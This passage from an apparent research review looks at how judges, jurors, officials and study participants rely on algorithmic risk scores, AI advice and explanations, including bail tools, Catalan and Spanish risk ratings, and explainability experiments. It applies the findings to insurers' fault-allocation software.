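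No group in the experiment received the recommendations without the quotations, a gap that Alufaisan and colleagues warned about. The assistant by itself was more accurate than unassisted students on every requirement, so the recommendations alone might have produced much of the same gain. There were also few seriously defective cases. Students correctly rejected 82% of them with the assistant and 73% without it, a difference of one decision out of 11.

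Even so, the design would transfer well to fault allocation where a chart applies. The handler would check a short list of facts, such as who had the green light, against linked passages or video frames. The design would be less useful for deciding what share is "just and equitable", since no passage in the file contains the answer.

Highlighting parts of a document is a simpler aid. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, tested this with 206 US law students, who answered questions about three legal complaints. Every student had an AI-written summary, and some also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Every second, software recorded which lines were on each student's screen.

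Students spread their time over the documents in almost the same way with and without highlighting. They did not read the coloured passages and skip the rest, which is one worry about highlighting. In one of the three complaints, highlighting seemed to make students read at a more uniform pace, but this effect did not appear in the other two. According to Worledge and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Nielsen and co-authors found that highlighting cut the time law students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time.

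Nielsen and colleagues used summaries that professional editors had judged acceptable. Their result is reassuring about how people read when the AI's summary is acceptable, but students might have behaved differently if the summary had been wrong and the highlighting had pointed to the wrong passages.

### A language model for trial judges in Pakistan

Experiments with real judges and language models are rare, and the largest took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

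Judges trained to use the tool used it about four times as much as judges who had access but had taken only the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. For a district with a typical share of them, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs that speed had harmed quality and found none. Appeals fell slightly, and the writing in judgments improved slightly. Neither result directly measures whether the decisions were right, and appeals may also fall because people challenge fewer bad decisions, as the UK credit experiment suggests. Mehmood and colleagues also did not record how often JudgeGPT gave a judge a wrong answer or what the judge did with it.

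In the chat logs, judges with specific training more often had the tool improve or summarise text, and less often asked it open-ended legal questions. A judge can easily check an edited version of a paragraph they wrote, but checking an answer about the law may take as long as researching the question themselves. Training people to choose tasks whose results they can check is therefore a plausible way to reduce overtrust, and it does not require the AI to explain itself. A claims handler could similarly have the software find the moment of impact in the footage, and be more careful about asking it who was to blame.

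### Jurors caught between a judge and an AI

A person deciding a case may get conflicting advice from a human expert and an AI. In a fault dispute, for example, an insurer's software might propose a 70:30 split and a mediator 80:20. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested a starker version of this conflict in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence.

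Online participants read about a woman who had killed her husband. In one version he had regularly abused her, and in the other he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. Participants then learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law disagreed. For half of them, the judge favoured prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half it was the reverse. All participants gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

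The facts of the case strongly affected the answers, which averaged 3.43 when the husband had been abusive and 5.20 when he had not. Whether the judge or the AI recommended prison made no significant difference. Watamura and colleagues had expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, but people did not. A second experiment, about a defendant who had killed his terminally ill mother, had the same outcome.

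Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data with an equivalence test, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. This test checks whether an effect falls within a range fixed in advance as negligible. The effect of swapping the judge and the AI did so in the experiment about the husband. The result was inconclusive in the experiment about the mother, so a small preference for one or the other remains possible. The mitigating facts had a larger effect than the source of the recommendation in both experiments.

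Every participant in these experiments received one recommendation for prison and one against, and nobody decided without advice. If participants had given both recommendations a lot of weight, the two would have cancelled out, and the results would look the same as if participants had ignored both. The experiments therefore show that participants did not prefer the judge's advice to the AI's, but they do not show how much participants deferred to either. Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues on a robbery and killing, in which participants deferred to sentencing recommendations from both experts and AI.

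More than half of the participants in the abuse experiment (948 of 1,735) failed at least one of three questions about what they had read, and the main analysis excludes them. Real jurors presumably pay closer attention, with a defendant in front of them. The judge and the AI also gave no reasons. A mediator who could explain why 80:20 was fairer might well influence people more than software that could not, but less than software that explained its answer more fluently.

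### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people rely too much on AI advice, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Psychologists would expect this to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure people see. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases that researchers have examined in jurors and professional judges.

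Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the remedy on judgements of guilt. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Participants could answer "high", "medium" or "low".

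One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The table shows how many people were right in the case where the AI was wrong.

| | AI first | Own judgement first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own judgement, without the AI's rating on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
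| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating were nearly twice as likely to judge the case correctly as people who had. But once they saw it, many abandoned the sound judgement they had written down, and much of that advantage disappeared. Their final answers were right in 43.2% of cases, compared with 34.2% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

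Few of them fully adopted the AI's rating. In the group that judged first, 10 of 74 people ended up agreeing with the wrong rating, 32 gave the right answer, and the other 32 settled on "medium", apparently as a compromise between their own judgement and the AI's. Compromise is even easier when fault is a percentage. A handler who moves from 20% to 30% because the software proposed 40% may feel they have judged independently.

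Judging first also lowers people's initial accuracy when the AI is right. Of the people who had seen its ratings, 63.2% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those still working alone. The second group had not yet seen the advice, so some of them may have caught up afterwards. But an insurer that permanently hid the software's answer would lose its help as well as avoid its mistakes.

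Agudo and colleagues repeated the test with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases, clearer witness statements and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. Where the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had already seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 among people who had not. The wrong advice still had an effect, even though the right answer was meant to be obvious. Most people in both groups still leaned towards innocence, so the advice mainly weakened their judgement rather than reversing it.

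Other evidence gives more support to having people judge before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's figure and then estimated again were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or never saw it. Judging first may therefore help with some tasks and some kinds of advice. All these participants were members of the public, and professionals may be harder to sway. *Man and machine* reports that AI advice has had little or no effect on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

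For an insurer, the most useful result of having handlers judge first may be the record it leaves. If handlers enter a fault ratio before seeing the software's, the insurer can see every file where the two differed and which way the handler moved. If those files were then checked independently, it could calculate how often its staff correctly switched and how often they correctly held firm. It could also send large disagreements to another handler who has seen neither figure, which would prevent the first handler from splitting the difference.

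## Field studies of judges and officials given algorithmic scores

Courts, prisons and police forces have for years given algorithmic scores to judges and officials, who must answer for their mistakes in a way that volunteers in an experiment do not. The main field studies come from criminal justice, where the tools forecast conduct, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. Software that divides fault instead assesses a past crash, and no later event will prove it right or wrong. The field studies are still useful for fault allocation because they show how people treat a computed recommendation when the decision is real and they are responsible for it.

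### A randomised trial of bail scores in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to require cash bail or release them on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that gives the judge separate scores for the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The tool calculates these three scores from nine factors covering age and criminal history, then uses a fixed formula to turn them into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

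The researchers randomly chose in which of 1,891 cases the judge would see the scores and the recommendation. They also knew what the tool would have recommended in the other cases, so they could count how often the judge's decision differed from a recommendation the judge had not seen. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
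| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the advice | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Differed when the advice was cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Differed when the advice was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the advice about 75% of the time when the judge saw it and 70% of the time when the judge did not, so seeing the advice changed the result in only a small share of cases. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

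Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because when the judge demands cash, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem, since both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to two fewer of these people per hundred defendants after seeing the scores, the judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily from two more.

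On this measure, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. The scores also did not clearly help the judge choose which recommendations to reject. Following every recommendation would probably have led to worse decisions than the judge made alone, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who did not need it. Frequent overrides, or departures from the tool's advice, were therefore not a sign of stubbornness here.

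The results come from interim data in one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. Their calculations suggest giving the judge the scores only for people with high scores on all three risks. Even that would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

They also replayed the cases with Llama 3, an open language model that is now well behind the best. The model received the same facts as the scoring tool and had to give a decision followed by a detailed explanation. It was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. No judge saw the model's answers, unlike in the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, so the replay tested the model and not anyone's reliance on it.

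### Kentucky judges return to old habits

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson complained that there was "virtually no evidence" on how risk tools affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. Kentucky had made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions, so these effects could be studied there.

In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's (2020) account of Stevenson's research. The rise was larger among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the news site that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

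The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without a money condition. This measure differs from Stevenson's because someone given cash bail may still pay it and leave.

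A researcher who stopped after a few months would have reported a large effect. An insurer could make the same mistake if it tests fault software for one quarter and assumes its staff will keep using it the same way. Staff could instead come to rely on the software more, checking carefully at first and approving everything a year later.

### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending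 fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

According to *Man and machine*, a defendant's age, marital status and employment each predicted more lenient treatment by judges than the tool recommended, while Black defendants received longer sentences. Some of these departures may reflect a legitimate difference in aims, since a judge can accept that young people reoffend more often and still think they deserve less punishment. The racial difference is much harder to defend, and it suggests that human discretion can add bias as well as remove it.

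A simulation by Stevenson and Doleac suggests that if judges had strictly followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and incarceration lower, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. That may be too optimistic, because judges may have imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score did not include.

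Whether overriding an algorithm helps depends on what the person adds. *Man and machine* describes research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. A claims handler could likewise override fault software because he noticed that driver A had no lights on, or because he distrusts driver B for coming from another city.

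Risk tools look better in before-and-after comparisons. *Man and machine* cites Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which the odds of incarceration fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. If half of a group would otherwise have been incarcerated, a 37% fall in the odds would reduce that share to about 39%. However, Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool may introduce other reforms at the same time, and their effects can easily be mistaken for the tool's in a before-and-after comparison.

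### Prison and police ratings in Spain

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their answers, which cover 10 items in the short version and 43 in the full one. The full version rates the risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm, as low, medium or high. About a hundred senior staff, called validators, confirm or change the rating, which can then influence decisions on prison leave and parole.

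They rarely change it, though the published figures differ:

- Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, put changes at only 1% of cases, as Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reported in El País.
- Camps also said that the tool and the validators agreed in "95% of cases, if not more", in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.
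- Staff had contradicted the tool in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,870 times, according to a La Vanguardia article that the Spanish magazine Telos cites.

These figures cover changes to the rating, not what happens to the prisoner afterwards. A psychologist in the prison service told Pascual that a high rating does not necessarily prevent release, because staff can shorten a period of leave or require an electronic tag. In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024), Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose company Eticas externally audited RisCanvi, says nobody measures how people handle its suggestions.

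Agreement may also be high because staff supply much of the tool's input. An official who thinks a prisoner is dangerous can record him as more impulsive or unstable, and the rating may then match the official's view without any override. But Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, says it tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If so, officials working alone would probably rate some prisoners higher, and the low rate of changes suggests they often accept the tool's lower rating.

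The tool is wrong more often than staff override it. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, found that the full version gave a high rating to only 28% of prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, and to 10% of those who did not. If 5% of prisoners reoffend, roughly the general rate in the audit, 50 out of 1,000 would do so, and 36 of them would have had a low or medium rating. About 94 of the other 950 would have had a high one. Someone with perfect hindsight would change about 130 of these ratings, while staff at the reported rates would change between 10 and 50. Staff don't have that hindsight, however, and a medium rating is a milder mistake than a low one.

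Spanish police rarely override their tool either. VioGén estimates how likely a man who has abused a woman is to attack her again, and each risk level comes with protective measures. Officers changed about 5% of its ratings, according to an earlier audit cited in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026). They may raise a rating but not lower it, so the figure cannot include cases in which an officer thought a rating was too high.

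### What the decision-makers were told

The Dane County trial compared a score with no score, so it cannot show whether the judge would have used the advice better with reasons attached. Of these studies, Albright's came closest to varying what judges read. It examined Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations changed but the risk predictions that judges saw stayed the same. Albright found that the recommendations affected bail decisions independently of the information about risk.

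This matters for the design of fault software because a handler who reads "70:30" can simply accept it, and may do so even if they would have reached a different figure from the same facts. If the software instead reports that "B was driving 15 km/h over the limit", the handler has to work out what that means for the ratio.

The Eticas audit of RisCanvi, the risk tool used in Catalonia, found that staff were confused about how it arrived at a risk level, had no training in how it weighted the factors and, in many cases, did not trust it. Yet according to other figures, they changed very few ratings. Because staff already act on the ratings, an explanation that raised their trust would do little for safety on its own.

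Dribia Data Research proposed a new model that would also show how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's rating, much like the Shapley values in the left-turn example. This could help staff notice that a rating depended heavily on an outdated record of drug use. But staff would not learn from it that the tool misses most violent reoffenders, which matters at least as much in deciding how far to rely on it.

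### Why overriding is common in some places and rare in others

| Setting | What counts as an override | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky bail | The median judge refuses to release a low- or moderate-risk defendant without a money condition | 63% |
| Dane County bail | The judge sees the recommendation and decides differently | 24.5% |
| Spanish police (VioGén) | An officer raises the risk level | About 5% |
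| Catalan prisons (RisCanvi) | Staff change the risk level | 1% to 5% |

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Rejecting a bail recommendation changes what happens to a defendant, while changing a risk rating alters only one part of a prisoner's file. *Man and machine* concludes that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, but it reviewed mostly American research on judges. The Spanish figures give more reason for concern about over-reliance by other officials.

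Martínez Cristóbal blames workload for much of the deference in Spain. Accepting a rating takes no time, while forming an independent view means going through the file. Police officers who disagree with VioGén must also write an extra report explaining why. Workload cannot be the whole explanation, since bail judges also have crowded schedules and still often depart from the advice.

Blame probably matters more. Martínez Cristóbal argues that when a prisoner on leave commits a crime, the institution treats it as a failure of the protocol if the official followed the tool, but as a personal failure if the official overruled it, which may lead to disciplinary action or bad press. The argument is plausible, though it rests on audits, legal sources and theories of bureaucracy rather than a measurement of what officials fear.

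In Kentucky, the same fear would encourage judges to override the tool, which often recommended release. A judge who releases someone can face public anger if that person commits a crime, but hardly anyone hears about a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily. The American Constitution Society connects the judges' behaviour to their incentives and argues for changing how states select judges. Dane County fits this explanation less well, because the judge there rejected nearly half of the recommendations to demand cash. The views of individual judges and the habits of a local court evidently matter too.

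Judges and other officials also differ in authority. A judge has the legal power to decide and expects to use it, whereas a prison psychologist or police officer works within a hierarchy that chose the tool. Claims handlers are closer to the second group because they work for the company that bought the software. They also have many files, and a driver who loses money because a handler accepted the software's fault ratio may never find out that anyone could have changed it.

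An insurer can change some of these pressures. It could let handlers change a ratio in either direction, and ask for a one-line reason whether they change it or accept it. It could also send a random sample of accepted and changed ratios to an independent checker, so that handlers are as likely to hear about approving a wrong ratio as about changing a correct one.

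## Experiments outside law on explanations that mislead or put people off

The field studies of bail, sentencing and prisons mostly gave officials a score without reasons, while the experiments on court rulings mostly used sensible reasons. Both leave open how people react when an explanation is empty, false or reveals a fault in the system. Researchers have tested this in experiments about poisonous mushrooms, Eurovision songs, job applicants and self-driving cars. No participants divided fault for a crash, so these experiments are better evidence of how an explanation can mislead people than of how many drivers or claims handlers it would mislead.

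### The average effect of an explanation

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Atf and Lewis call this moderate, but it is weak by most standards. Differences in explainability would account for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences in trust. Results also varied widely between studies, so explanations may matter a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others.

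More trust is only useful if decisions improve. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments that counted correct decisions. The measure was Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it were 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 would mean that explanations raised accuracy by about one point.

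| Comparison | g | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | Yes |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | Yes |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. Explanations seemed to help most (0.28) in the studies with a high risk of bias, which is a reason to doubt even the small average gain. Haag also found no significant difference between feature weights, counterfactuals and examples.

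These experiments had right and wrong answers, so the result applies better to choosing a chart entry than to choosing a "just and equitable" percentage. Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to a small one, as in the invented set of 100 crash files.

### Reasons with nothing behind them

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) report in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that Eiband and colleagues (2019) found placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information, can affect trust about as much as real ones. Drivers may be harder to satisfy, since Henning and Langenbach's participants thought decisions were fairer when the reasons dealt with the individual case.

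Spillner and colleagues tested a more deceptive kind of explanation, which they call bogus. It sounds plausible but has no connection to how the system reached its answer. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision songs, listened to a short clip of each and guessed whether it had finished first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

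The bogus explanations did not make people follow the AI more. When it disagreed with them, both groups switched to its answer only about 8% of the time. But people who had read the explanations reported more trust in the AI, with a median score of −0.22, compared with −0.55 for the other group, on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most.

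More worryingly, no participant remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, even though the researchers had told them that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. A driver could look for the same kind of mismatch in a fault report. If the software received video without sound and the report blames B for failing to use his horn, that reason cannot have come from the footage. B could only spot this if the insurer told him what evidence the software had received.

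An explanation may affect people who never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding an algorithm, which could lead them to rely on it without good reason. A link labelled "See how we calculated your share" might therefore make some drivers more willing to accept a ratio, even if they never open the link. A driver who stands to lose 3,000 has more reason than most people to click, so the effect could be smaller in a real claim. Still, a rise in acceptance wouldn't show that customers had read and understood the insurer's reasons.

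### Following a weak system

de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, recruited 215 people for a game in which they decided which mushrooms were safe to eat. Each person played once with an AI that was 96% accurate and once with an AI that was 60% accurate. Some saw only its recommendations, while others also saw either a counterfactual or the weight of each feature, such as the mushroom's smell.

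| | No explanation | Counterfactual | Feature weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the AI, from 0 to 7 (both games) | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.98 |
| Followed the accurate AI | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Followed the weak AI | 84% | 81% | 75% |

In a study by de Brito Duarte and colleagues, people who saw feature weights followed an accurate AI 18 percentage points more often than a weak one, while people without explanations followed both equally often. The feature-weight group's choices were better calibrated than any other group's, even though feature weights raised the trust people reported in questionnaires by a similar amount for both AIs. The researchers conclude from the reported trust that explanations seem to lead to over-reliance when a system's performance is not guaranteed, but their data on behaviour point the other way.

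One likely reason is that the display of feature weights also showed when a recommendation was uncertain. Players also learned after every mushroom whether they had chosen well. A claims handler rarely gets such feedback, and a driver in a first crash gets none, so showing them feature weights may help much less.

Counterfactuals did little in this game, and they may do little for judges too. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews with eight judges who saw counterfactual explanations of a pretrial risk score. Once the judges understood the explanations, they essentially ignored them. Counterfactuals are still useful to a driver who wants to contest a fact.

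An experiment on hiring found overtrust in people's actions as well as their words. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI's suitability scores. For three of the applicants, the AI's score was 40% too low. People departed further from the wrong scores than from the right ones, so they noticed something was wrong. But those who received explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. Explanations made little difference when the scores were right.

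The explanations seem to have made the wrong scores more convincing, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to make the mismatch between CV and score more obvious. This task is more like fault allocation than the mushroom game is, because the reviewer has a file to check and can partly correct the software's number. Suppose the software gives driver A 50% of the fault when the file supports 80%. A handler who sees only the number might correct it to 70%, while one who has also read a fluent justification might stop at 60%.

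### Faith in numbers

Numbers can make an explanation seem more informative than it is. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded explorers. All three made the same moves, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed the numbers that determined its choices. These were Q-values, estimates of how useful each possible move would be. The highest Q-value shows which move the robot will choose, but not why that move is good.

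People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and those with a background in AI were more inclined to do so.

Fault reports are full of numbers, and readers could place the same faith in a statement such as "B's speed added 12.5 points". Unlike a Q-value, the statement names a fact that B can contest, but the decimal point doesn't show how reliable the speed reading was. Insurers should also not assume that handlers with statistical training will be less easily impressed by numbers. However, the robots' task did not involve law, and drivers may be more sceptical of a number that costs them money.

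### Wrong explanations of good driving

Bad explanations can also reduce trust. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations in three versions each. The car always drove lawfully, and only its spoken and written explanation differed between versions. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, it said that it was braking for a pedestrian, that it was braking for a cyclist, or that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

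| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People lost confidence in the car's driving even though it had not changed. When the explanation misstated the car's action, confidence was 0.45 points lower if the stated action would have caused a crash than if it would not. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have had more or less confidence in a car that gave none.

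Whether it is rational to lose confidence in a car after a wrong explanation depends on how the car produces its explanations. If a separate program writes them, a mistake may reveal little about the driving. If they faithfully report what the car perceives, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist has misread the road, and passengers are right to worry that it will happen again. Errors in the explanation and the decision are more closely linked in a system such as TrafficRAG, where a misread video affects both the report and the ratio.

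The participants could also see the road, so they could catch the errors. B was at the crash and has a similar advantage over a claims handler who reads only the report when it gets the traffic light wrong. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

### When lower trust is the right result

An insurer could avoid such reactions by keeping its explanations vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested that approach on 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual self-driving car. On one ride, the explanations used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any mistakes in what the car had detected. On the other two, the explanations were specific, and about 5% of them were wrong on one ride and about 50% on the other.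 A wrong explanation might identify a car as a van, or a green traffic light as switched off. The car always drove safely.

| Average rating on a seven-point scale | Vague | Detailed, 5% wrong | Detailed, 50% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers became more anxious when detailed explanations showed that the car was often mistaken about its surroundings. When the detailed explanations were nearly always right, passengers were about as calm as they were with vague ones.

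Omeiza and colleagues designed the mistakes to have no effect on the driving, so it is debatable whether passengers gained anything by hearing about them. In a fault dispute, similar mistakes could cost someone money, because software that identifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, or a green light as off, may choose the wrong chart entry.

An explanation that reveals such a weakness has done its job, even if the driver trusts the system less. Suppose that disputing a ratio would cost B 200 in time and fees, and that he would win back 1,000 if the speed figure were wrong. Disputing is then worthwhile if:

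Chance that the figure is wrong × 1,000 > 200

Without an explanation, B puts that chance at 10%, so he expects to win back only 100 and accepts the ratio. If the insurer then tells him the figure came from driver A's recollection, he might raise his estimate to 40%. He would then expect to win back 400 and be right to dispute the ratio. If the insurer instead tells him the figure came from his own car's GPS, he might lower his estimate to 2% and be right to accept. Both explanations are useful to him, but a satisfaction survey would count the first as a failure.

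Trust can also fall too far. If a report calls B's grey car silver, he might reject its ratio even though the ratio doesn't depend on the car's colour. A good test of an explanation would therefore compare how much trust falls when the explanation reveals a serious error with how much it falls when the error is trivial. The passengers who were less confident after a mistake that implied a crash made roughly this distinction.

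### Why human experts seem easier to understand

B may distrust the software partly because he thinks he knows how a person would have decided. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue in *The Human Black-Box* that this sense of understanding is often an illusion. Young (2022) reports in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, a British Psychological Society digest, that they asked people about a human expert or an algorithm that had to judge whether a defendant would reoffend, read an MRI scan or choose whom to hire. People thought they understood the human's process better in all three cases.

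Another group first had to explain how the human expert or the algorithm would decide, which usually makes people more realistic about what they know. Their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, but fell further for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two ratings disappeared.

People seem to assume that a human expert thinks as they would. Participants who were told that non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending felt they understood the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When participants instead considered how they differed from a radiologist, they felt they understood the radiologist less, but how well they felt they understood the algorithm again did not change.

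The illusion can affect whether people accept a system. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 participants. People were reluctant to use medical AI partly because it seemed hard to understand and partly because they wrongly thought they understood how doctors decide.

The illusion could be even stronger for car accidents, because most drivers think they can tell who caused a crash. B may imagine a claims handler looking at the photographs and asking who should have stopped, but that would not explain why the handler chose 70:30 rather than 80:20. Even the judges who created Japan's chart set its percentages somewhat arbitrarily. However, a judge who publishes reasons gives the parties something to examine and appeal, while a handler may send only a percentage.

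Recognising the illusion is a reason to demand more from human experts too, but it does not make the software more reliable. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that holding accurate algorithms to stricter standards of transparency than less accurate people may be harmful. Young replies that this depends on the algorithms being more accurate, and that clear evidence that they are would do more to persuade a sceptical public. An insurer could supply such evidence by having independent checkers compare the ratios set by its handlers with those set by its software, without knowing which were which.

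## Studies of blame when a machine drove, advised or judged

Even a system that makes fewer mistakes than people will make some, and someone has to take the blame. Who is blamed affects who pays, and may affect how carefully a human reviewer checks the next file. Most experiments on blame involve self-driving cars that helped cause a crash. Only a few involve software that helped judge a case, which is closer to an insurer using AI to divide fault.

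### Judges and a self-driving taxi

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 trial judges in the United States and Canada an invented case in which a taxi hit a pedestrian. In the version on fault, which 531 of them decided, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. Light reflecting off a mirrored building made the road look clear, either to the taxi's human driver or to the sensors of a driverless taxi. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

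On average, judges assigned 52% of the fault to the taxi's side when the taxi drove itself and 43% when a person drove. The judges came from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, where a claimant who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing. A judge who gave the average answer would award the pedestrian 52% of her loss when the taxi drove itself and nothing when a person drove. Among the actual judges, 67% let her recover something from the company when the taxi drove itself, compared with 51% when a person drove.

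The gap also depended on the human driver's name. Judges in Minnesota and Texas assigned the driver 39% of the fault when the name was Brad, 43% when it was DeShawn and 47% when it was Bonnie. Bonnie's share did not differ significantly from the self-driving car's. Some of the apparent leniency towards human drivers may therefore have been leniency towards men.

Rachlinski and Wistrich call the judges biased against self-driving cars. The fault percentages alone don't prove it, because a judge could reasonably forgive a person for being briefly blinded by glare and still expect engineers to have prepared the sensors for it. The difference in awards from the other 436 judges is harder to justify. They read that the company had admitted full liability for hitting a man in a crosswalk, and they only had to set damages for his pain and suffering. His injuries were the same in both versions, but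 the average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove.

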